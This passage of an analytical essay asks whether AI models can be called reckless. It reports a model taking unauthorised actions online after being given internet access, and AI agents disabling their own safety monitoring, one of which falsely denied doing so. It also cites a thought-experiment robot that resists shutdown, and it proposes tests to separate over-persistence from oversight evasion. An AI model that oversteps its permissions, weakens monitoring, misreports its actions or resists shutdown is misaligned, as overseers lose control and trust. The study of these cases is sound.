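| Some signs that the outside machine is real | Stops or asks when it notices them | Notices them and continues | Continues |
| An easy way to get the flag inside the exercise | Stays inside | Stays inside | Goes outside anyway |

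The signs in the first row have to be strong enough for the model to notice, or a reckless model and a mistaken one will behave alike. The model's written reasoning can help tell them apart, since a model that writes that a server looks real and then attacks it has come close to conscious disregard. But that reasoning may not fully reflect what produced the action. A repeat test can also mislead because, as Arghal and colleagues note, a system with bad goals may behave well when that serves those goals.

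Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. This case may be harder to excuse as a mistake, although the model might still have misunderstood which systems it was allowed to touch.

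### OpenAI's agents and their monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One agent later denied this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, roughly meaning that the agents were trying too hard to finish their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

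Over-persistence would not make the act unintentional. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a robot resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. It has no hostility toward its owners, but it intends to stop them from switching it off so that it can fetch the coffee. If an agent weakened monitoring because it got in the way of a task, the agent intended to weaken it, and only its further aim could be called benign.

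OpenAI could test whether the agents were trying to avoid oversight by giving them an equally easy way to finish the task with the monitoring intact. An agent that was only over-persistent should then have no reason to touch the monitoring, while one trying to avoid oversight might weaken it anyway. If the agents had misread their instructions, telling them clearly that the monitoring was off limits should stop them.

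The false denial looks like concealment, but establishing that requires separate evidence, because an agent may also give a wrong account if it no longer has a record of what it did. Investigators would want to know whether the agent could access that record when it answered, and whether it accurately reports other actions that nobody would criticise.

### Description or prediction

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On that view, to call a model reckless is mainly to predict that it will take similar risks again when a task conflicts with signs of danger. Arghal and colleagues want more than predictive usefulness, because two systems can behave alike in every test so far and still differ internally in ways that matter later.

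A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to predict how it will behave. Describing the model as "reckless" is useful if it leads staff to test the right situations and the model behaves as they expect, whether or not the model was aware of anything. This isn't enough to assign blame, because the criminal law's definition of recklessness requires a person to be conscious of a risk. Neither an accurate prediction nor a probe that finds information about danger inside a model would establish that the model was conscious of a risk.

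Courts can mostly leave that question open, because the people they can punish or order to pay are the developers and operators, as Ayres and Balkin argue. But developers have an interest in how they describe their models' behaviour, since "over-persistence" sounds much milder than "evading oversight". So Anthropic did well to give METR, an outside research group, access to its staff and to transcripts from before and after the incidents.

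A finding that a model was reckless doesn't mean that its developer was. In July, Anthropic could say it had believed its models were cut off from the internet. If it ran the same tests again without checking the connection, it could no longer say it was unaware of the risk.
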